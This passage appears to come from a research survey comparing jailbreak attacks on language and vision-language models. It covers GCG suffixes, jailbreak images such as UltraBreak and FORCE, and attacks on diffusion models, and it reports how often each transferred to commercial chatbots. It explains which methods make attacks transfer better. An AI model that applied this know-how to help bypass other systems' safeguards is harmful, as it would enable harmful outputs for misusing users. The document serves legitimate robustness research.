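Comparing attacks by success rate alone can favour whichever ran longest. Counting iterations is a poor way to correct for this, because one iteration of GCG usually checks hundreds of candidates, while one of PAIR involves a rewritten request and a reply. Boreiko and colleagues instead counted floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps, and found that random search had the highest success rate for a given amount of computation. Random search used a hand-written template that needed no optimisation, so some of its advantage came from human effort that the count leaves out.

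Counting operations also helps to show whether a model is robust or just takes more computation to attack. On 50 requests to Llama2-7b, random search succeeded 90% of the time with no limit and 62% of the time under the pair-count limit, where it needed about 1.5 times as much computation. Under a limit on perplexity computed by the target model, success was again 62%, but the attack needed 4.5 times as much computation as under the pair-count limit. A researcher with little computing power might have stopped early and concluded that this second limit gave better protection.

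*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a score that gives a successful attack less credit the more steps it took. With this adjustment, GCG's scores on three model families fell by 7.0 to 8.7 percentage points. The reduction was modest because GCG often finds its best suffix early, although it runs to the end of its budget. The suffix with the lowest loss did not always produce a harmful answer, so extra iterations can lower the loss without improving the attack.

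### How success grows with computation and model size

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues measured these trends mainly on classifiers built from language models, for tasks such as spam detection. They did not need a judge because a wrong label is easy to verify. Their models ranged from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, and they attacked each input separately with a ten-token GCG suffix.

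Success rose smoothly with computation for every attack and model family, with no sign of a threshold below which a model was safe. The results were plotted as odds, on a scale where each step multiplies the odds by ten. As an invented example, suppose that ten times as much computation multiplies the odds of success by ten. An attack that works 1% of the time would then work 9% of the time with ten times the computation and 50% with 100 times. A low success rate at one computation budget is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe at a larger one.

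Model size had a less consistent effect. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Larger Pythia models needed more iterations to reach the same success rate, while Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed similar numbers. Each iteration takes more compute on a larger model, so an attack can require more compute even when the model is no more robust.

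The trend was clearer in the one test with chatbots, where larger Qwen2.5 models with safety training resisted GCG better than smaller ones on harmful requests. Howe and colleagues attribute this to the safety training, because larger classifiers also learned more from each example when trained on attacked inputs.

Such training greatly increased the computation attacks needed. On the spam task, an attack using a millionth of the computation that originally trained a Pythia model succeeded half the time before the defence and less than 10% of the time after it. But at every model size, when defenders doubled the computation they used for this training, attackers could keep a 2% success rate by less than doubling their own. This advantage was smaller against larger models, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually take less computation than attack if that trend continues.

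### Small bounds and users with nothing to hide

Small bounds come from research on image classifiers, where researchers usually worried about changes that people would not notice. A shared bound also made results comparable, and Boreiko and colleagues credit it with much of the field's progress.

A small perturbation bound makes sense for a third party who needs to avoid notice, but a malicious user has no reason to stay within one. A defence proven to withstand every change of up to 8/255 would guarantee nothing against that user, who could make a larger change, and Qi and colleagues rule out such defences for this reason. Carlini and colleagues also see no inherent reason to keep distortion small, but they report it to show how easy the attack is. Reporting ε is useful for that purpose even when the attacker doesn't need to be stealthy.

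A provider cannot enforce the perturbation bound ε, because ε measures distance from the original image and the provider receives only the altered one. It can check length and perplexity, since these are properties of the submitted text. Limits on them constrain all users equally, whether or not they need to avoid notice.

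## Do text attacks transfer to models the attacker cannot inspect?

Some text attacks transfer to models the attacker cannot inspect, but not reliably. In 2023, suffixes optimised on small open models jailbroke several commercial chatbots, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but almost always failed on Claude 2. In later tests on open models, a single suffix could work on every request to one model and on none to another. Most of the evidence on closed models comes from systems that their providers have since replaced.

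### The 2023 results on commercial chatbots

Zou and colleagues used GCG to search for suffixes that worked on several requests and several surrogate models at once. Each search used 25 harmful requests and ran for 500 steps. Two searches used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna as surrogates, with different random seeds. A third also used two sizes of Guanaco, another open chatbot. The team then tested the three suffixes on five commercial models, using 388 other requests.

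| What the user sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request and an instruction to begin with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Suffix from Vicuna (better of two) | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
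| Success with any of these suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

In the last row, the attacker gets up to four tries per request, using each of the three suffixes separately and then all three joined together. PaLM 2's replies varied from run to run, so the team sampled eight for each input and counted a success if any of them complied. Its 66.0% success rate is therefore based on up to 32 replies per request.

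Claude 2 complied with only about eight of the 388 requests. Some of its resistance may have come from a filter that Anthropic's chat website appeared to run, which blocked some messages before they reached the model. Zou and colleagues got a harmful answer from Claude 2 by first playing a word game with it, but a person had to devise that step.

Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's replies, which makes it a partial copy of GPT-3.5. Zou and colleagues suggest that this explains why GPT-3.5 was the easiest target. Vicuna's training can't fully explain transfer, because the suffixes also worked on PaLM 2 and Claude 1.

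All five models are now outdated. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions date from March 2023, and "Claude 1" was Claude Instant, a smaller and faster model than the main Claude at the time. Zou and colleagues shared their results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, and expected their published examples to stop working.

The suffixes also transferred well to open models. Success was close to 100% on several models that the team had not optimised against, but markedly lower on ChatGLM-6B. Pythia-12B had one of the highest rates, but this is little evidence of the suffixes' effect, because the model also complied almost every time when the user simply asked it to begin with "Sure, here's".

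### Inconsistent transfer between open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the searches with the same groups of surrogates, optimising three suffixes for each group, and tested the suffixes on 13 open models. They measured how much each suffix raised the rate of harmful answers compared with using no suffix, and averaged the increase over the three.

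Suffixes from two of the three groups had some effect on MPT-7B, and those from Vicuna alone also worked to some degree on Guanaco-7B. The average rise was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and one version of Starling-7B. Meade and colleagues' test was easier than the original in one respect, because they used the same 25 requests to search for suffixes and to test whether they transferred.

The models that resisted had all undergone safety training with preference optimisation, which uses comparisons between replies to make a model more likely to give the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is one form of it. Developers of other models had relied on fine-tuning alone, in which a model learns to imitate example replies.

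Fine-tuning can teach a model to refuse harmful requests without making it hard to attack. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has no safety training, on replies from the safety-trained chat version. The resulting copy gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of plain requests on average across five benchmarks, compared with none for the chat version. But suffixes optimised against the copy often succeeded, and did so within the first few steps of optimisation, while the chat version was much slower and harder to attack.

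Transfer followed a similar pattern. Using the most effective of 21 suffix sources for each target, Meade and colleagues saw almost no transfer to Llama-2-7B or Starling-7B, but a good deal to fine-tuned models such as Koala-7B. One exception was OpenChat-3.5, which resisted transfer despite having no preference-based safety training. The comparison also can't fully separate the effect of the training method from that of the amount of safety training, because a company that uses preference optimisation may have done more safety training of every kind.

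Starting from a more resistant surrogate didn't help. Meade and colleagues optimised suffixes against the six preference-optimised models, singly and in pairs, and found no consistent transfer to other models. Suffixes didn't transfer reliably even between the two sizes of Llama 2. But many of these searches had failed on the surrogate itself. Suffixes optimised on Llama-2-13B raised its harmful-answer rate by an average of only 4 percentage points, and a suffix that hardly works on its own surrogate is a poor test of transfer. The Vicuna suffixes' failures to transfer are better evidence, because the attack worked well on Vicuna.

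### Do the two studies conflict?

Meade and colleagues say their results don't contradict the earlier ones. When they used the original judge, they reproduced some of those results, including the strong transfer to GPT-3.5. They saw little transfer to GPT-4, but caution that OpenAI may have changed its models or added filters since the earlier experiments.

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from how each team summarised results from several suffixes. Suppose one of an attacker's three suffixes works for 60% of requests on some target model and the other two never work. The average success rate is 20%, but an attacker who tries all three succeeds on 60% of requests. Meade and colleagues report averages, while the highest figures from Zou and colleagues count a request as a success if any suffix worked. Both measures are legitimate, since the average shows how well a suffix from one search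 is likely to work and the combined rate shows how often an attacker can succeed with a few tries.

Meade and colleagues also measured success differently. They say the original study searched replies for refusal phrases, which tends to overestimate success. They instead used Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta that labels replies as harmful or harmless. They chose more varied requests, because the original set was repetitive, with 25 requests that mentioned bombs. They also tested more open models with preference-based safety training.

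The word "universal" caused some of the confusion. Meade and colleagues call transfer inconsistent if a suffix from one group of surrogates fails on most other models, and unreliable if most searches don't produce a good suffix. The 2023 suffixes could meet both definitions and still jailbreak GPT-3.5. Meade and colleagues don't claim that preference-optimised models have no transferable suffixes, only that GCG rarely finds them.

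Both teams found that suffixes transferred to GPT-3.5, which is a preference-optimised model. Preference optimisation therefore doesn't guarantee resistance to transferred attacks, at least when the surrogate was trained on the target's replies.

### What makes one model a good surrogate for another?

Gupta and colleagues tested text suffixes, without images, on 16 adapter-style VLMs that combined language models from the Gemma, Mistral and Llama families with various vision encoders. They optimised each suffix against two VLMs from the same family, using 25 requests, then tested it on the other 14.

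A single suffix could succeed 100% of the time on some of the 14 models and never on others. There was some sign that the attack worked better on VLMs whose language model came from the same family as the surrogates'. Sharing a vision encoder made little or no difference, which is unsurprising because the attack never uses it. All 16 models were small research models, and some shared a language model, so the highest rates may reflect transfer between closely related models more than they indicate how well the attack would transfer to an unfamiliar commercial system.

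Some successful suffixes made a model begin in the affirmative style of the training examples, but others led models to give detailed harmful answers that looked nothing like those examples. Gupta and colleagues take this to mean that a successful suffix can act as a general instruction to override the model's usual behaviour, which would help explain why it can work on other models.

Transfer can also be much stronger in one direction than the other. Ball and colleagues generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests on two small models, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 3 billion. They then tried a sample of each model's suffixes on the other. Suffixes from Llama transferred better to Qwen than Qwen's did to Llama. Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama so rarely that the researchers couldn't use a statistical analysis of 9,900 combinations of request and suffix to identify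 what predicted success.

Ball and colleagues describe Llama 3.2 as more aligned than Qwen. The result could mean that a strict surrogate produces stronger suffixes, since a suffix that works on a strict model should also work on a lenient one. It could equally reflect a difference between the targets. Qwen was also more vulnerable to its own suffixes than Llama was to its own, so it may be vulnerable to almost any suffix, wherever it was made. Testing both sets of suffixes on a third model would help to separate these explanations. The closest evidence, from Meade and colleagues, doesn't favour strict surrogates, although many of their searches on such models had already failed on the surrogate itself.

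Both Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 were trained with preference optimisation, so this is another case of a suffix transferring between two such models. Simply dividing training methods into robust and vulnerable ones doesn't explain this transfer.

### Attempts to improve transfer

Attackers can optimise against a larger group of surrogates. When Zou and colleagues added Guanaco to Vicuna, the attack's success rate rose from 2.6% to 37.6% on Claude 1 and from 34.3% to 47.4% on GPT-3.5, but fell from 34.5% to 29.1% on GPT-4. They made only one suffix with the larger group, so some of these differences may be due to luck in the search. Joining the suffixes together worked well on GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 more often failed to understand the long input and asked the user to clarify.

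GCG adds up the surrogates' gradients token by token, which is simple only when the models divide text into the same tokens, so Meade and colleagues could not combine Gemma or Starling with Llama 2. Using more surrogates doesn't always produce a better suffix. Liu and colleagues used two versions of GCG as baselines, one run on the target itself and the other on several models. The multi-model version did better on OpenChat-3.5 (78.1% versus 69.4%) but worse on Llama 2 (15.9% versus 19.5%).

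Stopping the search earlier can improve transfer. In the four-surrogate run, success on closed models rose during the first half of the 500 steps, while the loss was falling quickly. In the second half, the loss levelled off and success on the closed models declined. Zou and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, meaning that the suffix had become too specific to the surrogates. The suffix with the lowest loss, which they used for their main results, may therefore not have been the one that transferred best. An attacker who can't test suffixes on the target has no direct way to tell when to stop.

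Ball and colleagues added a term to GCG's loss that favours suffixes which push a model's internal activations away from its refusal direction, the average difference between its activations on harmful and on harmless requests. They tested this on Llama 3.2 with 20 requests, trying every suffix on every request. The best setting raised the success rate from 1.38% to 2.14%. A different term, which rewarded changes at right angles to the refusal direction, raised it from 1.45% to 2.65%. If either term had too much weight, the attack did worse than ordinary GCG. The gains are proportionally large but amount to at most 1.2 percentage points. They also concern transfer between requests on a single model, and Ball and colleagues did not test whether the new suffixes worked better on other models.

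A suffix from one model can also be the starting point for a search on another. Liu and colleagues tested this by running the first stage of their search, which targets only the opening token, on one model and the second stage on another. They again used the same total number of steps as ordinary GCG. The table shows success rates on unseen requests.

| Where the search began | Llama 2 | OpenChat-3.5 | Mistral |
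|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCG on the target | 19.5% | 69.4% | 84.4% |
| Starling | 29.6% | 79.2% | 81.8% |
| Mistral | 28.9% | 71.7% | 84.3% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 25.2% | 81.1% | 78.6% |
| Llama 2 | 39.0% | 78.6% | 86.8% |

Starting from another model's suffix helped on Llama 2 and OpenChat-3.5, but it made little difference or made the attack worse on Mistral, where ordinary GCG already succeeded most of the time. On Llama 2, starting from a suffix found on Llama 2 itself worked even better, so part of the benefit came from searching in two stages rather than from reusing another model's suffix. The second stage needs the target's gradients, so the method saves effort for someone who already has the target's weights but doesn't help against a closed model.

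Rewording requests by hand can help more than any of these refinements. When the suffixes failed on GPT-3.5, one of the researchers on the 2023 paper spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request, and nearly all of them then succeeded. Replacing a single phrase was often enough. This was tested only on GPT-3.5, and repeated rewording also gives the attacker extra tries.

### Diffusion language models

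A diffusion language model starts with a reply made entirely of blanks and fills them in over several steps, rather than writing from left to right. At each step it predicts all the missing tokens, keeps the highest-confidence predictions and leaves the rest blank for the next step. Attack suffixes are usually designed to control the first few words of the reply, but controlling those words may matter less for a diffusion model.

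Dumitrescu, Lek and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries*, report successful transfer from an ordinary language model to diffusion models, but the attack changes the model itself rather than the text of a prompt. They identified a small set of units associated with refusals in Qwen2.5, then switched off the corresponding units in Dream and Fast-dLLM, two diffusion models built from Qwen2.5's weights. Dream then gave harmful answers to 73.2% of requests, compared with 1.9% before the change. For Fast-dLLM, the rate was 86.3%, up from 7.0%.

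This is good evidence that the diffusion models inherited Qwen's refusal mechanism. But the attack requires altering the target's internal workings, so it can't be used on any model behind a chat service.

Text suffixes have been less successful in tests. In *GCG Attack On A Diffusion LLM*, Neyroud and Corley (2026) optimised suffixes on Qwen 2.5, tried them on the diffusion model LLaDA and then continued optimising them on LLaDA. They also ran searches on LLaDA from random starting points. Both approaches largely failed on a sample of 50 requests.

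These searches were very small. The longest on LLaDA tried 1,920 candidates (60 steps of 32), compared with 256,000 in a standard GCG run. The loss also takes a lot of computation for a diffusion model, because it is an average over random patterns of blanks and the recommended estimate takes 128 runs of the model for each candidate. It was also a poor guide to which attacks would work. In one set of ten altered requests, the only one that worked had the third-highest loss. A better search might find suffixes that these missed.

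He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context*, ran GCG directly on a newer version, LLaDA-1.5, and it succeeded on 16% of requests. They observed that a word such as "Sure" could appear early in the process, but later steps could still turn the reply into a refusal. Suffixes transferred from another model are unlikely to work better on a diffusion model than suffixes optimized using its own weights.

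He et al. contrast their 16% rate on LLaDA-1.5 with a rate of about 50% for GCG on Llama-3-8B from a different study. The comparison is weak because reported rates for GCG on Llama 3 models vary widely, and Zhu et al. found only 16.4%. The low rate on LLaDA-1.5 may therefore reflect the test conditions as much as the model's use of diffusion.

### Newer closed models

More recent transfer attacks on closed models mostly don't use GCG suffixes. In a separate experiment, Dumitrescu and colleagues used a diffusion model to rewrite harmful requests, steering it away from wording that activated its own refusal-related units. They did this locally, with 20 attempts per request, then sent the finished prompts to the target models. They report success rates of 86.9% on Qwen2.5-7B, 77.1% on Llama-3-8B and 74.3% on Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite.

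The rate on Gemini-2.0-Flash was 83.3%, compared with 54.7% for NeuroStrike, an earlier method that trains a separate model to write the attacks. These are high rates for attacks prepared without access to the target. But Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite is a small, inexpensive commercial model, so its vulnerability doesn't show that Google's largest models were equally easy to attack.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and has since replaced, is the only leading closed model of the past two years with a result here. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes a method by Lüdke and colleagues that uses an open diffusion model. The model is given a harmful reply and fills in a request likely to have produced it. The method doesn't optimise each prompt or use the target's weights. The survey reports a success rate of 53% on GPT-5 over 100 attack attempts. With up to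 2,000 attempts, the method succeeded on every request to Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B.

If the GPT-5 figure allows 100 attempts per request, the success rate for any single prompt could be very low. An attack that works 0.75% of the time has about a 53% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries. In that case, a provider that limits repeated attempts, or suspends accounts that make them, could prevent many of these successes. The method also depends on the diffusion model that does the writing. Neyroud and Corley briefly tried it with LLaDA as the target, and their first attempts failed completely.

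None of these experiments tested a gradient-optimised suffix on a closed reasoning model, and none covered the frontier models of late 2026. The high success rates from 2023 can't replace such tests, because almost every suffix already failed on Claude 2 at the time, and GCG now often works poorly even on open models whose weights the attacker has.

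## Do image attacks transfer to models the attacker cannot inspect?

Jailbreak images transfer even less reliably than jailbreak text. An image optimised to make one VLM comply with harmful requests usually has little or no effect on another, and such images have almost always failed on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Images that change what a model reports seeing transfer far better. In one set of tests from 2026, they worked on ten commercial models about three-quarters of the time.

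### Toxic language transferred in 2023

Qi and colleagues reported the first signs of transfer in their toxicity tests. On InstructBLIP, the best image made on MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic outputs from 34.2% to 57.5%, close to the 61.3% reached by an image made on InstructBLIP itself. But for each pair of models, they tested four images on the target and picked the best.

MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP also have similar designs. They use the same type of vision encoder, and each feeds images into a 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna whose weights its developers left unchanged. Transfer to the third model, a LLaVA built on Llama-2, was much weaker. The best transferred image raised its share of toxic outputs by 11.4 percentage points, compared with 43.1 points for an image made using that model.

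The kind of toxicity also changed, as the transferred images mostly made LLaVA's language coarser. The attack optimised its images on sentences that were mostly insults to particular groups. The most effective image made on LLaVA itself raised the share of outputs attacking an identity group from zero to 10.2%. The best transferred image raised that share to only 0.6%, but it raised the share containing profanity from 5.0% to 13.9%.

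Toxicity is also a weaker test than compliance, because an output can count as toxic without following a harmful instruction or containing any useful information.

### The largest search for transferable jailbreak images

Schaeffer and colleagues tested compliance directly on more than 40 open VLMs. Many came from Prismatic, a collection of VLMs whose developers varied one component at a time, and the team built 18 more from newer language models. With these models, they could check whether transfer depended on a shared vision encoder, a shared language model or the language model's safety training. Claude 3 Opus rated how harmful and how useful each reply was, and the team compared each optimised image with the unoptimised image it started from.

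They first attacked 30 VLMs one at a time. Every image jailbroke the model it was made for but had little or no effect on any other model. Varying the starting image, the set of requests used in the optimisation and other factors did not change this.

Optimising an image against several models at once did not make it transfer either. The team made three groups of eight VLMs and optimised one image against each group. Each image worked on all eight models in its group, even on requests it had not been optimised for, but failed on every model outside the group.

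Strong refusals can't easily explain these failures, because the images failed to transfer even to models with weak defences. The Prismatic models had no safety training after their developers added vision, and some were built on language models that had never had any.

### Transfer between near-identical models

To find out when attacks do transfer, Schaeffer and colleagues compared VLMs that started from the same components and differed in one detail of their later training. On the attacked model, the score for harmful and useful replies reached about 87.5%.

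| How the target differed from the attacked model | Result on the target |
|---|---|
| Trained on additional image-and-text data | Score rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60% |
| Trained for three passes through the same data instead of one | About 40%, compared with about 30% without the attack |
| Trained in two stages instead of one | No transfer |

In the second case, transfer faded gradually. The image worked better on versions of the model that had trained for only a quarter or half of a pass longer. A provider that keeps training a model may therefore weaken old attack images without intending to.

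The third result is surprising because the two models began with the same parts. One-stage training trains the projector and the language model together from the start, while two-stage training first trains the projector alone, with the language model fixed. The result suggests that how image features enter the language model strongly affects transfer.

The team then took nine of these closely related VLMs, set one aside as the target and optimised an image against the other eight. The image transferred strongly, with scores near those on the attacked models, except when the target was the two-stage model. Optimising against groups of two worked less well.

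An attacker would need several near-copies of the target to use this method. These might be available if the target is a company's private, lightly retrained version of a public VLM, but that is much less likely if a leading developer trained the target from scratch.

Despite their failed attempts, Schaeffer and colleagues "do not claim that transfer attacks against VLMs do not exist". Limited computing power kept them from trying more sophisticated attacks, and they wrote that a different optimisation method might have changed their findings significantly.

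### A disputed success

Niu and colleagues had earlier reported the opposite result, that images optimised against three versions of MiniGPT-4 also jailbroke four other open VLMs. Schaeffer and colleagues found several problems with the evidence for this claim.

The earlier paper judged success by searching for refusal phrases, and it gave no rates for the same models without an attack. Its success rate of about 25% on LLaVA was roughly what Schaeffer and colleagues saw on their own VLMs without an adversarial image. They also sent LLaVA the request from the paper's main example of transfer, without an image, and the reply was nearly identical to the one the paper had credited to the attack.

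The images may still have had an effect, but some of the reported differences were around 5 percentage points, and Schaeffer and colleagues saw rates vary by 10 points between runs because the models' replies are random. Differences that small can't establish transfer without a no-attack rate and repeated measurements.

### Images compared with text on the same targets

Rando and colleagues tested both kinds of attack using the same surrogate, the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon. Their images never worked on the larger Chameleon. They also tried a LLaVA-1.6 model built on Llama 3, which gave harmful answers to 8.8% of the 80 test requests with no attack. With each of six images, the rate was 10.0%, or one more request.

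GCG suffixes made on the same surrogate did better. The best one raised LLaVA's rate to 41.3%, and the best rate on the larger Chameleon was 6.3%, compared with zero for the images. But results varied widely between suffixes. The best LLaVA suffix came from a search over ten requests, while one from a search over 20 requests reached only 7.5%, slightly below the rate with no attack.

Here text attacks transferred better than image attacks, even though image attacks had been more effective on the surrogate, so success on the surrogate is a poor guide to transfer. The comparison has a weakness, because some image attacks may have exploited the smooth substitute for Chameleon's tokeniser, which no other model contains.

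### An image attack built to transfer

Cui and colleagues developed UltraBreak, an attack that transferred between open models from different developers using a single surrogate, Qwen2-VL with 7 billion parameters. UltraBreak combines the loss based on meaning with restrictions on what the image can look like.

One restriction comes from random transformations. At every step, the attack slightly rotates and resizes the image, places it at a random position on a blank background, and computes the loss on the result. A VLM divides a picture into patches, so a shift of a few pixels changes the contents of every patch. An attack that depends on exact pixel values in exact places will stop working when the image moves, so the optimiser has to find larger shapes that still work after these changes.

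The other main restriction is a penalty on total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of four pixels with brightness 0, 0, 1 and 1 has a total variation of 1, while a row with 0, 1, 0 and 1 has the same average brightness but a total variation of 3. The penalty therefore discourages speckle but allows bold shapes with clear edges.

Without these restrictions, the optimised image had no recognisable structure. Adding random transformations produced patterns resembling text, and adding the penalty made them smoother and easier to recognise. Cui and colleagues suggest that these patterns transfer because VLMs from many developers learn to read text in pictures.

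The attack raised the average rate of harmful answers from five models other than the surrogate from 5.96% to 52.19% on AdvBench, from 40.57% to 71.05% on SafeBench, and from 35.10% to 58.50% on a third set of requests, MM-SafetyBench. Older image attacks made on the same surrogate transferred only to some models. On SafeBench, the method of Qi and colleagues raised the rate on Qwen2.5-VL from 14.29% to 28.89% and on GLM-4.1V from 46.03% to 67.62%, but lowered it on Qwen-VL-Chat and LLaVA. On AdvBench, the average rate across the five models with this method was 5.61%, slightly below the rate with no attack. Another method, which optimises an image and a text suffix together, succeeded on 70.00% of requests to the surrogate but averaged 5.19% on the other models.

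### How much of that came from the image?

Some of UltraBreak's success comes from its fixed wording, which tells the model how to begin and structure its answer. To separate the effect of the wording from that of the image, the table shows the share of AdvBench requests that received harmful answers in tests by Cui and colleagues.

| Model | Request alone | With added wording | With wording and image |
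|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (surrogate) | 0.38% | 10.19% | 72.69% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.92% | 10.38% | 71.92% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.00% | 0.38% | 35.77% |
| GLM-4.1V | 2.12% | 2.12% | 30.00% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 21.35% | 91.15% | 92.88% |

On LLaVA, the wording caused nearly all of the increase, and the image added less than 2 percentage points. On the other three targets, the image caused most of the increase. Their average rate was about 4% with the wording alone and 46% with the image as well. The headline average includes LLaVA, and leaving it out makes the case for image transfer stronger.

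The wording can also reduce harmful answers. On SafeBench, GLM-4.1V gave harmful answers to 46.03% of plain requests, 7.62% of requests with the wording, and 66.03% of requests with both the wording and the image. Adding the image to the wording therefore raised the rate by 58 points, but the full attack raised it by 20 points over plain requests.

A further control would pair the wording with an ordinary picture, since any picture might change how a model responds. The closest test used an adversarial image made without the restrictions. That image worked on 63.27% of AdvBench requests to the surrogate, but on 2.31% to Qwen2.5-VL and 9.42% to GLM-4.1V. The full attack is therefore unlikely to succeed on those two models merely because a strange picture is present.

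The attack needed both the restrictions and the loss based on meaning. With the restrictions and the usual exact-token loss, its success rate on Qwen2.5-VL was 2.88%, hardly better than without the restrictions. The complete method reached 35.77%. Cui and colleagues explain that the restrictions make the loss uneven and hard to minimise, and that the loss based on meaning smooths it out.

The attack also raised average StrongREJECT scores on AdvBench, from 0.02 to 0.27 on Qwen2.5-VL, from 0.02 to 0.19 on GLM-4.1V and from 0.18 to 0.79 on LLaVA. The averages for Qwen2.5-VL and GLM-4.1V are low mainly because the attack failed on most requests to those models. If those failures scored close to zero, the successful answers averaged roughly 0.75 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.63 on GLM-4.1V. Cui and colleagues conclude that the successful answers contained detailed information that someone could misuse.

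These results are consistent with the earlier failures. Without its restrictions, the attack resembles the methods that Schaeffer and colleagues used, and it transferred poorly to the same models. The better results came from changing the optimisation, as Schaeffer and colleagues had thought might be possible, and did not depend on attacking more models.

### Small commercial models

Cui and colleagues also tested three inexpensive commercial models, using a selection of requests that left out the most harmful ones.

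| Model | No attack | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.00% | 38.78% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 28.00% | 42.00% |
| Claude-3-haiku | 6.00% | 16.00% |
| Average | 20.00% | 32.26% |

Judging by the percentages, each model probably received about 50 requests, so each increase would represent only five to seven more harmful answers. The paper reports no results for the added wording alone on these models, so it is unclear whether the image caused the increases. On GPT-4.1-nano, the older attack that combines an image with a text suffix did almost as well, at 37.78%.

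Larger targets may be even harder to attack. When Cui and colleagues varied model size, transfer generally improved with a larger surrogate and declined with a larger target. The largest target they tested had 32 billion parameters. They expect that larger surrogates could make the attack work on larger targets, but lacked the computing power to test this.

### GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

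In *FORCE*, Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025) tested jailbreak images on three leading commercial models of that year. Their method modifies PGD to search for perturbations that still work after small changes to the image, and to weaken fine-grained patterns when the attack relies on them too heavily. They made all the images using LLaVA-1.5, with a perturbation bound of 32/255.

For each request, the researchers generated up to 100 images and counted a success if any of them led the model to give a harmful answer. The table shows the results on AdvBench.

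| Target model | Ordinary PGD | FORCE |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 35.2% | 43.8% |
| Idefics3-8B | 29.8% | 36.0% |
| InstructBLIP | 25.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 1% |

The commercial models did worst on a benchmark called HADES, which pairs each request with a related harmful picture. FORCE succeeded there on 19% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5% to Claude Sonnet 4 and 3% to GPT-5. Lin and colleagues report an average improvement of 70% on commercial models, but this is a relative figure, and on GPT-5 the method succeeded on one or two more requests out of 100.

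The main results omit how often the models gave harmful answers without an attack, so the higher figures are hard to interpret. In tests by Cui and colleagues, for example, LLaVA-v1.6 gave harmful answers to 21.35% of plain AdvBench requests with no adversarial image. With 100 tries per request, a model like this might reach 35% just because its replies vary randomly. When Lin and colleagues allowed only one image per request on another benchmark, FORCE's success rate on LLaVA-v1.6 fell from 69% to 26%, the same as for ordinary PGD.

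Low success rates are easier to interpret. If an attack appears to succeed on only one request in 100, even with 100 images and a judge that sometimes raises false alarms, it has essentially failed. Two of the open models, Qwen2.5-VL and Llama-3.2-Vision, were almost as resistant on AdvBench as the commercial ones. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the models' architecture, which they classify as early-fusion. But Qwen2.5-VL has a projector like the adapter-style models, so its safety training could matter at least as much.

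The choice of surrogate may also have weakened the attack. On the same AdvBench requests to Qwen2.5-VL, UltraBreak succeeded 35.77% of the time with one image, and FORCE succeeded 2.7% of the time with up to 100. UltraBreak used a surrogate from the Qwen family and a different loss, and its wording alone had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-VL. Cui and colleagues also found that LLaVA-v1.6, a newer relative of the surrogate in *FORCE*, was the weakest surrogate they tried. The near-zero success rates on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 therefore show only that these particular images failed, and images made with a better surrogate might succeed more often. All three commercial models date from 2025, and their successors have not been tested against a jailbreak image that transfers well between open models.

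### Images that change what a model sees

A perception-changing attack instead aims to make models misdescribe a picture. The attacker takes a source picture, such as a photograph of a dog, and a target picture, such as a street market. The attacker then perturbs the source until other models describe it as the target, even though it still looks like a dog to a person.

These attacks usually use versions of CLIP as surrogates, so they don't need a VLM. CLIP is a widely available model trained on pictures and captions. It converts both into vectors, and a picture and its caption get similar vectors. The attack changes the source picture's pixels to bring that picture's vector close to the target picture's, using a loss that doesn't involve harmful text or refusals.

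Li and colleagues drew attention to this approach in 2025 with M-Attack, reporting success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 in their paper's title. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retested M-Attack on ten newer commercial models in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, where its success rate averaged 36.2%. Their own method, O-Attack, averaged 77.1% with the same three surrogates and the same perturbation bound of 16/255.

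| Target model | M-Attack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 77.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 42.8% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 38.2% | 80.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 37.6% | 85.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 23.9% | 64.6% |

The labels "Claude 4.6" and "Gemini 3.1" don't show the models' sizes. For these two, the paper cites documents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, neither of which was its developer's largest model.

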